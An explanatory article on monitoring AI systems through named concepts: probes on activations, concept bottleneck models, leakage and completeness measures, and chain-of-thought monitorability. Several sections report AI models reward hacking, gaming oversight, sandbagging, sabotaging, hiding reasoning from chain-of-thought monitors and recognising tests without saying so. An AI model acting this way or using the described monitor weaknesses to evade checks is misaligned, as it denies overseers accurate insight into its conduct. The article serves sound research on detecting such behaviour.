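# Choosing the concepts through which AI systems are monitored

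## What it means to monitor an AI system through concepts

Concept-based monitoring means watching a running AI system for properties that people can name, such as deception, a cyber attack or a high-stakes situation. A monitor can look for these properties in the text the system produces or in the intermediate numbers its neural network computes, which nobody can read unaided. Either way, somebody has to decide which properties to watch for and what each one includes, and those decisions limit what the monitor can catch.

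Suppose a user asks a language model for a script that tries a list of stolen passwords against a company's mail server, and the model begins to write it. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs a stack of layers for each token, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into a new list, typically thousands of numbers long. An activation is the list that one layer computes for one token.

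A small classifier takes the activations of one layer as its input. Its designers trained it on activations from texts with and without cyber attacks, so that it returns a number near 1 for an attack and near 0 otherwise. Such a classifier is a probe, and "cyber attack" is its concept: a property that a person can name and recognise in examples. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

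$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squeezing function. The weights cover every number in the activation because researchers looked for one neuron per concept and didn't find it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* has a toy version with three neurons. A researcher feeds the model texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35), a direction in three-dimensional space. A new activation of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) points in a similar direction, and multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.585. An activation of (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives only 0.08, so the text is probably not about cats.

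The monitor is the whole system around the probe. It combines the probe's scores for individual tokens into one score for the reply and raises an alarm if that score is above a threshold, say 0.5. The alarm might stop the reply or send it to a human reviewer.

Researchers used probes to study neural networks before using them to monitor AI systems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the popularity of probes to studies from about 2015 to 2018 that tested whether a layer's activations contained syntactic categories, semantic roles or the length of a sentence. A linguist who found sentence length in a layer had learnt something about the network and needed nothing more from the probe, but a monitor also has to be right about the next reply, when the user may be trying to evade it.

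### Where the concepts enter

In the mail-server case, the model would have written the same script without the probe. Designers can instead make the model decide through concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a fixed list of concepts from its input, then computes its answer from those predictions. A filter for user requests might score "asks for working code", "names somebody else's computer" and "asks how to stay hidden", then accept or refuse based only on those scores. If the list lacks a concept that the task needs, the filter makes more mistakes, which its designers can measure. They get no such sign when a probe is missing, because the model answers as well as it did before and no alarm sounds.

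Probes are attractive because they take little compute to run and don't change the model. *Monitoring concepts*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, says a probe might flag hidden misalignment, meaning aims or conduct at odds with what the developers intended, even when the model's behaviour looks safe. It estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents work on this and lists papers on probes for strategic deception and for persuasion in conversation. A recent commercial example is *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a good grade by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task) and has built probes to detect it.

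A third arrangement doesn't require a list of concepts chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels, represents each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and people or other models then work out what the features stand for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into a prose description and another turns the description back into an activation. With either method, someone still has to go through the output and decide which of it matters. Feature dictionaries also have unpredictable gaps, and the prose descriptions sometimes contain false claims about the text the model was given.

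### Scores, thresholds and errors

Below are ten invented replies with the scores that a "cyber attack" probe might give them, in descending order.

| Reply the model is writing | Attack? | Score | Alarm at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware aimed at a hospital's files | yes | 0.97 | yes |
| Working exploit for an unpatched mail server | yes | 0.91 | yes |
| Fake login page for a bank | yes | 0.78 | yes |
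| Lecture notes on how a famous computer worm spread | no | 0.71 | yes |
| Script that tries stolen passwords on many accounts | yes | 0.64 | yes |
| Firewall rules for a small office | no | 0.42 | no |
| "Backup" script that secretly sends a colleague's files to an outside server | yes | 0.35 | no |
| Tests for a payments program | no | 0.22 | no |
| Summary of a novel about a bank robbery | no | 0.10 | no |
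| Pancake recipe | no | 0.04 | no |

The true positive rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, here four out of five, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one, here one out of five (the lecture notes), or 20%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the monitor then catches only three attacks. At 0.3, the monitor catches all five but also flags the lecture notes and the firewall rules.

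AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless reply, so it measures the ranking without needing a threshold. Five attacks and five harmless replies make 25 pairs. The lecture notes outscore two of the attacks and the firewall rules outscore one, so the attack scores higher in the other 22 pairs and the AUROC is 0.88. A probe that guessed at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. A good AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Half of these ten replies are attacks, but hardly any replies in ordinary traffic are, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

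All three measures also depend on the labels in the second column, which a person wrote. A designer might well label the "backup" script data theft rather than a cyber attack. The probe and its ten scores would stay the same, but there would now be four attacks and six harmless replies. The attack would score higher in 23 of the 24 pairs, raising the AUROC to 0.96. The true positive rate at 0.5 would rise from 80% to 100%, because the script, which the monitor still lets through, would no longer count as a miss.

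### What the designer chooses

Labeling the "backup" script involves choosing how broad a concept should be. A designer also chooses which concepts to monitor and how many, which examples represent each one, and what error rate to tolerate.

The monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows several of these choices in practice. The monitor is a language model that reads transcripts instead of activations, but it also needs a list of concepts to look for. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company increased the number of categories of misaligned behaviour from six to eleven to be more comprehensive, and graded each case by severity from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

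The severity threshold for an alarm greatly affects how many cases go to human reviewers. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra write a new final turn for each, and ran the monitor over the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks at severity 3 or higher and 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2. An alarm set at severity 3 would have sent reviewers only those 34 tasks, while one set at severity 1 would have sent them about 7,400. We can't tell from these counts how many of the 7,400 were worth a reviewer's time.

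Defining how broad a concept is takes more care than a one-word label suggests. In the same card, the company tracks "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how others will grade, reward or monitor it. It also tracks a narrower concept within metagaming, "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Six days after publication, the company revised the section to explain how the two are related. In one test, it planted a vulnerable server as bait and instructed the monitor not to count general awareness of an evaluation as awareness of the bait.

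A language model can follow an instruction like that because it is given the concept in words, whereas a probe learns the concept only from examples. If the probe's designers want the concept to exclude awareness of evaluations in general, they have to include examples of that awareness labelled "no".

### Why read activations at all

Some models reason in writing before they answer, and this writing, called the chain of thought, is easier to monitor. It is in plain language, so a second model can check it for any concept someone describes. The method depends on how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls monitorability. For example, a model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes that intention down.

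Developers have begun to report that their newer models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability researchers had turned towards immediate safety work. One reason was the worry that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He concludes that techniques which inspect activations directly have become more urgent.

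The most detailed measurements concern GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had Astra perform tasks while a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed its answer. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything. Its score combined the true positive rate with the true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate). Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought, and in several tests it largely disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of equal length. The gap remained even for long chains in two tests, where a change to the task shifted Astra's answers and its written reasoning justified them without mentioning the change.

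Astra also has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning. The company told models to follow arbitrary rules there, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When told to think about anything but the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered the question correctly.

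Text is still useful evidence. The findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade, and the company found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated prose. In one set of tests, a sensitive monitor with access to everything Astra wrote and did caught nearly all the sabotage. Actions alone reveal highly destructive behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, because a bad result from a model that is holding back looks like one from a model that cannot do better. A reading of the model's internal state would be most useful in cases like this. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) accordingly calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and the system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation.

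The trend seems to have continued. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it had the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. This result calls for caution because OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation, the monitor came from the same family as the model it was checking, and access to the reasoning generally helped in the company's own tests on GPT-6 Astra.

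A decline in the value of written reasoning as evidence does not make activations good evidence, but there is some direct evidence that activations hold information the writing omits. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used prose descriptions of the model's activations to estimate how often it recognised that it was being tested. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the estimate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned a test in its visible reasoning. Nobody can check such an estimate against the truth, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether it changed as expected. It was higher on evaluations than in real use, and it fell when they rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic.

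The list of concepts is harder to change when a monitor reads activations instead of text. A developer can extend a text monitor by adding a definition to its instructions, then run it again over old transcripts. To monitor activations for a new concept, the developer has to train a probe on labelled examples. Applying that probe to past conversations requires either stored activations or running the model over the text again.

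## Making a model decide through a fixed list of concepts

Researchers built concept bottleneck models for recognising faces and animals as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from picture to answer soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert an ordinary neural network. The method gives one layer exactly one neuron for each concept on the list, and trains each neuron to predict its concept.

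The resulting model has two parts. A network $h$ takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each concept. A smaller function $g$ takes only those scores and returns the answer:

$$\hat{c} = h(x), \qquad \hat{y} = g(\hat{c}) = g(h(x))$$

The hats mark predictions, while $c$ and $y$ are the true concepts and the true answer. (Here $h$ is a network, not an activation as in the probe's formula.) Often $g$ is a weighted sum, which a person can check by hand.

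### One bird, worked by hand

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows by six visible features. To show the arithmetic, this example uses four of those features, with invented scores and weights. In it, a photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with its chest in shadow, and a positive total means "Savannah".

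| Concept | True value | Score from $h$ | Weight in $g$ | Contribution | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | no | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Warm-coloured chest | no | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| White throat | yes | 0.8 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Striped chest | yes | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 | +3.0 |
| Constant | | | | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−1.7** | **+1.0** |

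Converting the total of −1.7 to a value between 0 and 1 gives a 15% probability of Savannah, so the model wrongly predicts "Le Conte's". Someone who knows neither species can still see that the chest is striped and change that score from 0.1 to 1. After this correction, called an intervention, $g$ recomputes the total and the probability of Savannah rises to 73%. If they also set "warm-coloured chest" to 0, the probability rises to 90%.

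A radiologist can also use interventions to explore what-if questions. For example, she can delete a bone spur from the model's list of findings and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis. She learns what the model relies on, but nothing about what causes arthritis.

Because $g$ receives only the concept scores, the table should show every cause of the answer, which makes it attractive for monitoring. With the request filter described earlier, a reviewer could see which concepts led to a refusal and how much each one counted. This holds only if each score carries information about its named concept and nothing else. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows that graded scores such as 0.3 can also carry other information about the input, a problem known as leakage. The table also doesn't explain why $h$ gave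 "striped chest" a score of only 0.1, because $h$ is as hard to interpret as any other neural network.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires examples labeled with both the concepts and the answer. It adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the labels. Let $L_Y$ be the loss on the answer and $L_{C_j}$ the loss on concept $j$, and let $i$ index the training examples. Koh and colleagues compared three methods.

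Independent training fits the two parts separately, and $g$ learns from the true concept labels:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_h \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(h_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_Y\big(g(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Sequential training fits $h$ in the same way, but then fits $g$ to the predictions of $h$, so that $g$ can adapt to the mistakes $h$ tends to make:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_Y\big(g(\hat{h}(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big)$$

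Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat{h}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{h,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(g(h(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(h_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concept scores count toward the total loss. A common loss for yes/no predictions is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the truth. For the sparrow, this loss is 1.87 for the wrong answer and 3.80 for the four concept scores together. With $\lambda = 1$ the total is 5.67, most of it from the concepts. With $\lambda = 0$ the concepts add nothing, and the model is an ordinary network. With $\lambda = 0.01$ they add only 0.04, so training can use the concept neurons for almost anything that improves the answer.

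### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In one, the model had to identify which of 200 species a photographed bird belonged to, using 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The attribute labels for the 11,788 photographs were noisy, so the researchers gave every photograph of a species the majority label for each attribute. In the other task, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Radiologists had assessed these findings for each image individually.

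The X-ray columns below give the root mean square error, roughly the size of a typical error on the rating scale. The bird columns give the share of wrong predictions. The standard model was not trained on the concepts, so the researchers trained probes on its activations to predict them.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray findings | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
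| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the standard model using about a quarter of the training data. The X-ray task suits a bottleneck because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade. On the birds, the standard model was more accurate. On both tasks, the bottleneck models predicted the concepts better than the probes did, so a designer who knows the list before training gets some benefit from building it into the model.

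To test interventions, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray findings cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did best once all ten were correct, since its $g$ was trained on true labels, but it did slightly worse than the others with no corrections. In a joint X-ray model trained with $\lambda = 0.01$, substituting the true labels made the grades slightly less accurate, because the neurons no longer matched their named concepts well enough for $g$ to use those labels.

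The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before accuracy rose much, partly because the researchers chose the groups at random. Corrections were also harder to enter in the sequential and joint versions, where $g$ took raw scores rather than probabilities, so there was no obvious number for "yes". The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. Corrections worked better in a joint model that passed on probabilities, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

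Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds of each species onto their own kind of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share attributes such as wing colour, so each attribute appears against many backgrounds, and the background is less useful for predicting it. They warned that an arbitrary list of concepts might not give this protection.

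### Corrections by real people

Looking up the true label is an optimistic substitute for a person's correction, because a person may misjudge a concept or not bother to correct it. Bogani and colleagues ran a study with 705 participants. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The other group told the two sparrows apart. Some participants worked alone, some saw only the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could also change those concepts. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80% of them.

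| Help from the model | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The small differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant. Over a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. The rest identified sparrows with 86% accuracy, significantly better than people given the answer alone, though they may have been more motivated. Leaving out the people who never changed a concept made no difference for the emails. In the email task, people changed 22% of the concepts that disagreed with the data set's labels, but also 9% of those that agreed. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% and 5%.

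Most concepts in AI monitoring are more like "time pressure" than "striped chest", so the email results are probably the better guide. In one encouraging result, when the model misclassified an email, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. Seeing the concepts seems to have helped them notice that the model was wrong.

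### Intervening on a model without a bottleneck

Most models in use have no bottleneck, and retraining a large one to add it is expensive. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to apply concept corrections to an existing network, using a small set of examples with concept labels. They first train a probe $q$ to predict the concepts from the activation $z$ at a middle layer. When a person supplies corrected concepts $c'$, the method searches for a new activation $z'$ that the probe would read as $c'$ and that stays as close as possible to the original:

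$$z' = \arg\min_{\tilde{z}} \; \lambda L_C\big(q(\tilde{z}), c'\big) + d(z, \tilde{z})$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two activations, and $\lambda$ now weighs agreement with the person against closeness to the original. The remaining layers then compute a new answer from $z'$. The researchers measure a model's "intervenability" as the average drop in its loss after such corrections. They can train the later layers to increase intervenability while keeping the earlier layers and the probe fixed.

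Existing networks responded to corrections on pictures of animals even without the extra training, but not on chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to say whether an image showed any abnormality, with 13 findings from radiologists' reports as the concepts. A probe on the ordinary network predicted the findings with an average AUROC of 0.743, almost the same as the bottleneck model's 0.744, although the bottleneck model did better on a measure that gives more weight to rare findings. Yet editing the activations to match the true findings did not improve the ordinary network's answers. The researchers suggest that the network may not have relied strongly on those findings. A monitor that reads activations could have the same problem, because a probe can detect a concept accurately even if the concept has little influence on what the model does.

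After the extra training, corrections helped this network more than they helped the bottleneck model. It was also more accurate before correction, with an AUROC of 0.808, against 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such losses of accuracy as common in strict bottlenecks, which may discard information the task needs but the list doesn't cover. Ordinary networks also beat the bottleneck model in simulated data where Laguna and colleagues deliberately left out relevant concepts.

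### Concept bottlenecks in language models

Classifying text is close to the original setting. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT propose between 208 and 476 concepts for each of four tasks, such as judging whether a restaurant review is positive. A second model scored every text by its similarity to each concept, so people didn't have to label the concepts by hand. The resulting classifiers came within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary ones on film reviews and news, and were slightly more accurate on the other two tasks.

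A user can remove a concept by switching off its neuron. When the researchers switched off "overpriced" in the restaurant model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly complaining about the price. The neuron had made the predictions for the other 21% negative even though those reviews had no clear complaint about price.

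How the researchers prepared the labels may explain part of this. ChatGPT had proposed the concepts separately for each class, and a correction step set a concept's training score to zero in every text from another class. If "overpriced" came from the list for negative reviews, then a positive review that mentioned high prices was labeled as lacking the concept. The neuron would learn something like "overpriced, in a bad review". This step raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it made the concept names less reliable for anyone monitoring the model.

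Generating text is harder, because no list of a few hundred concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unnamed neurons beside the named ones. The model could then do most of its work through the unnamed layer and ignore the concepts. To discourage this, the researchers trained a classifier to find the listed concepts in the unnamed layer, while training that layer to defeat the classifier. They then increased the activation of one concept's neuron and checked whether the generated text matched the concept. On a task with 14 topics, it matched 76% of the time, up from 21% without the training against the classifier. They also built a chatbot with four named neurons, two of which marked the user's request as harmless or harmful. These two neurons identified harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy on the test set, so the model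 has a built-in detector that a monitor can use.

A much larger attempt came in February 2026, when the company Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters (Guide Labs, *Steerling-8B*, 2026). Its list has over 33,000 named concepts, and an automatic annotator labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with them. In the developer's own tests, reported in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the model scores within about 10% of the benchmark average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In the developer's experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with scale, and larger models passed more of each prediction through concepts.

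The concept layer sits just before the output. The score $\ell_y$ of each candidate token $y$ is an exact sum, like the one for the sparrow:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is a residual, the part that no concept accounts for. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but the company's *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* also lists about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, plus the residual. A monitor limited to the named concepts would therefore miss some causes of the output, but it could measure how much those causes contributed and send the model's reply to a reviewer when the named concepts explain little of the output.

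The sum also leaves out the computation that produced the concept scores. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes an alternative that exposes concepts at several layers, so a monitor could follow more of the computation. That method learns its concepts during training instead of taking them from a list, so someone has to work out afterwards what they mean.

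## What happens when the list leaves out something the task needs

The lists for birds and knee X-rays came from people who already knew how to tell the species and grades apart. Someone listing concepts for a request filter has no such guide and may leave out something the task needs. Designers will notice if this makes the model less accurate. But the model may instead pass the missing information through the scores for the listed concepts, and then it seems to work well.

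### How complete is a list?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a model's accuracy can be recovered from a set of concepts:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the best accuracy any predictor can reach from the concept scores alone, $A_{\text{model}}$ is the full model's accuracy, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time, and the best predictor using only its concept scores reaches 70%. Guessing gives 50%, so the completeness is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5.

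To find $A_{\text{concepts}}$ for an existing network, the researchers train a small network to turn the concept scores back into an activation, then let the original model's remaining layers compute the answer. This takes less computation than training a new predictor from scratch, and the result depends on the model. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) later proved a related bound in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. If the activation can be reconstructed closely from the concepts, and the later layers don't magnify small differences, the concepts can also reproduce the model's outputs closely.

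A list of important concepts can still be very incomplete. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose answer is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of several fair coin flips, which is true when an odd number of the coins are heads. Someone who sees every coin except one can only guess the answer. With ten coins, a list of nine therefore has a completeness of 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1. Few real tasks are this extreme, but some monitoring tasks have a similar structure. For example, whether a working exploit is an attack depends heavily on whether the server's owner agreed to a test, and a long list of technical concepts can't make up for leaving that out.

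### How the missing concept gets through

Take the XOR of two fair coins, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and suppose the list contains only $c_1$. A predictor that receives the true value of $c_1$ is right 50% of the time, whatever rule it follows. A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a graded score instead, and the score might look like this:

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Correct answer | Model's score for $c_1$ |
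|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | yes | 0.9 |
| true | true | no | 0.7 |
| false | true | yes | 0.3 |
| false | false | no | 0.1 |

Every case with $c_1$ scores above 0.5 and every case without it scores below, so the model classifies $c_1$ perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But the exact score also depends on $c_2$. A flexible predictor can learn to output "yes" at 0.9 and 0.3 and "no" at 0.7 and 0.1, and so be right every time. Even a predictor with a single cut-off is right 75% of the time if it outputs "yes" only above 0.8.

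This is called leakage, which means that the score for a concept carries information beyond whether the concept is present. Joint training, which fits the concepts and the answer together, rewards leakage. Under the logarithmic loss from the sparrow example, the scores in the table give an average concept loss of 0.23, while scores of exactly 1 and 0 would give zero. But the scores in the table also let the model reduce its answer loss from 0.69 to almost zero. A designer can give the concept loss more weight, but the model could then leak through smaller differences, such as that between 0.99 and 0.98.

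Leakage also makes corrections harmful. Suppose a reviewer replaces each score with the true value of $c_1$, 1 or 0, and the predictor treats 1 like 0.9 and 0 like 0.1. The predictor's accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, although the reviewer made no mistakes.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that pathologists read from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't on the list. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for the grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that hidden information, and the new recommendation may have little to do with her correction.

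### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares the model with the best predictor that receives the true concepts. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the surplus:

$$\Lambda = \max(A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{true concepts}},\ 0)$$

For the coins, this is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. The measure can't detect leakage when the true concepts already allow perfect accuracy, because no model can do better than that.

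Two other measures from 2025 use information theory. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$, which is one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information $I(a; b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $b$. For each concept, Parisini and colleagues compare what the model's score $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the answer with what the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

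$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

In the coin example, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is 1, the maximum, because the answer can be predicted perfectly from the score for $c_1$ but not at all from its true value. A companion measure tests whether the scores for two concepts predict each other better than their true values do.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts at once:

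$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Researchers have measured leakage as the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the true concepts are known, minus the uncertainty that remains when the model's scores are known as well. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare the classifiers' losses. They tested the method on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. In nearly every set-up, the estimates fell as the leakage was reduced, but how steadily they fell depended on the type of classifier. A few estimates were negative, although the true value cannot be below zero.

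CTL can identify which concept leaks but may miss information that appears only when several scores are combined. The measure from Makonnen and colleagues can detect such information, though it doesn't identify the concept responsible. All three measures require true labels for both the concepts and the answer, which a team monitoring for deception may not have.

### Accurate models that fail when corrected

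Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. They replaced every concept score with its true value and measured how far each model fell short of a predictor trained on true values.

| Data | Model | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Less leaky | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
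| | More leaky | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | Less leaky | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| | More leaky | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Solid shapes | Less leaky | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | More leaky | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The two solid-shapes models differed in design only in the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Across eight data sets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for solid shapes, and was 0.72 for the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. CTL is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't replace testing corrections directly.

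The researchers also removed concepts from five data sets, which lowered the accuracy of a predictor given the true values of the remaining concepts from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. They trained models on the full and shortened lists at three settings of the concept weight. The shortened list produced more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

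Leakage can also occur with a complete list if the part of the model that computes the answer from the concepts is too simple. The researchers changed three tasks so that a weighted sum of the concepts could no longer give the right answer, but kept a model that used one. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons. This is awkward for designers because a weighted sum is the easiest predictor for a person to check.

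Kalampalikis and colleagues show that an incomplete list can have a large effect. Their task was to sort pictures of clothing and accessories into ten classes, using eight broad categories as concepts. One category, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so the categories can't distinguish these three classes even when every category is identified correctly.

| Model | Pictures classified correctly |
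|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 92.7% |
| Predictor given the true categories | 60.0% |
| Ordinary bottleneck with graded scores | 91.2% |
| Two bottlenecks with yes/no concepts | 52.3% and 57.7% |
| Graded scores with restricted connections | 57.1% |
| Restricted connections plus a side channel | 92.4% |

The ordinary bottleneck beat the predictor with the true categories by 31 points, but its accuracy fell to that predictor's level when the researchers corrected its concepts. The leaky scores also inflate the completeness measure. With chance at 10%, the formula gives about 0.60 for the true categories but 0.98 for the leaky scores, so a designer who calculated completeness from the scores alone would conclude that the list lacked almost nothing.

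### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding each score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but it lowers accuracy, as the two yes/no models in the table show. Those models also learn how the concepts depend on one another, and they took about 5 and 28 times as long to train as the ordinary bottleneck. Rounding may not stop leakage entirely. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which yes/no concepts still leaked, though less than graded ones. For example, a model could wrongly report that a concept is absent whenever some unlisted property is present, and the predictor could learn to infer the property from those mistakes. Under independent training, the predictor can't learn such a code because it is trained only on true concept labels.

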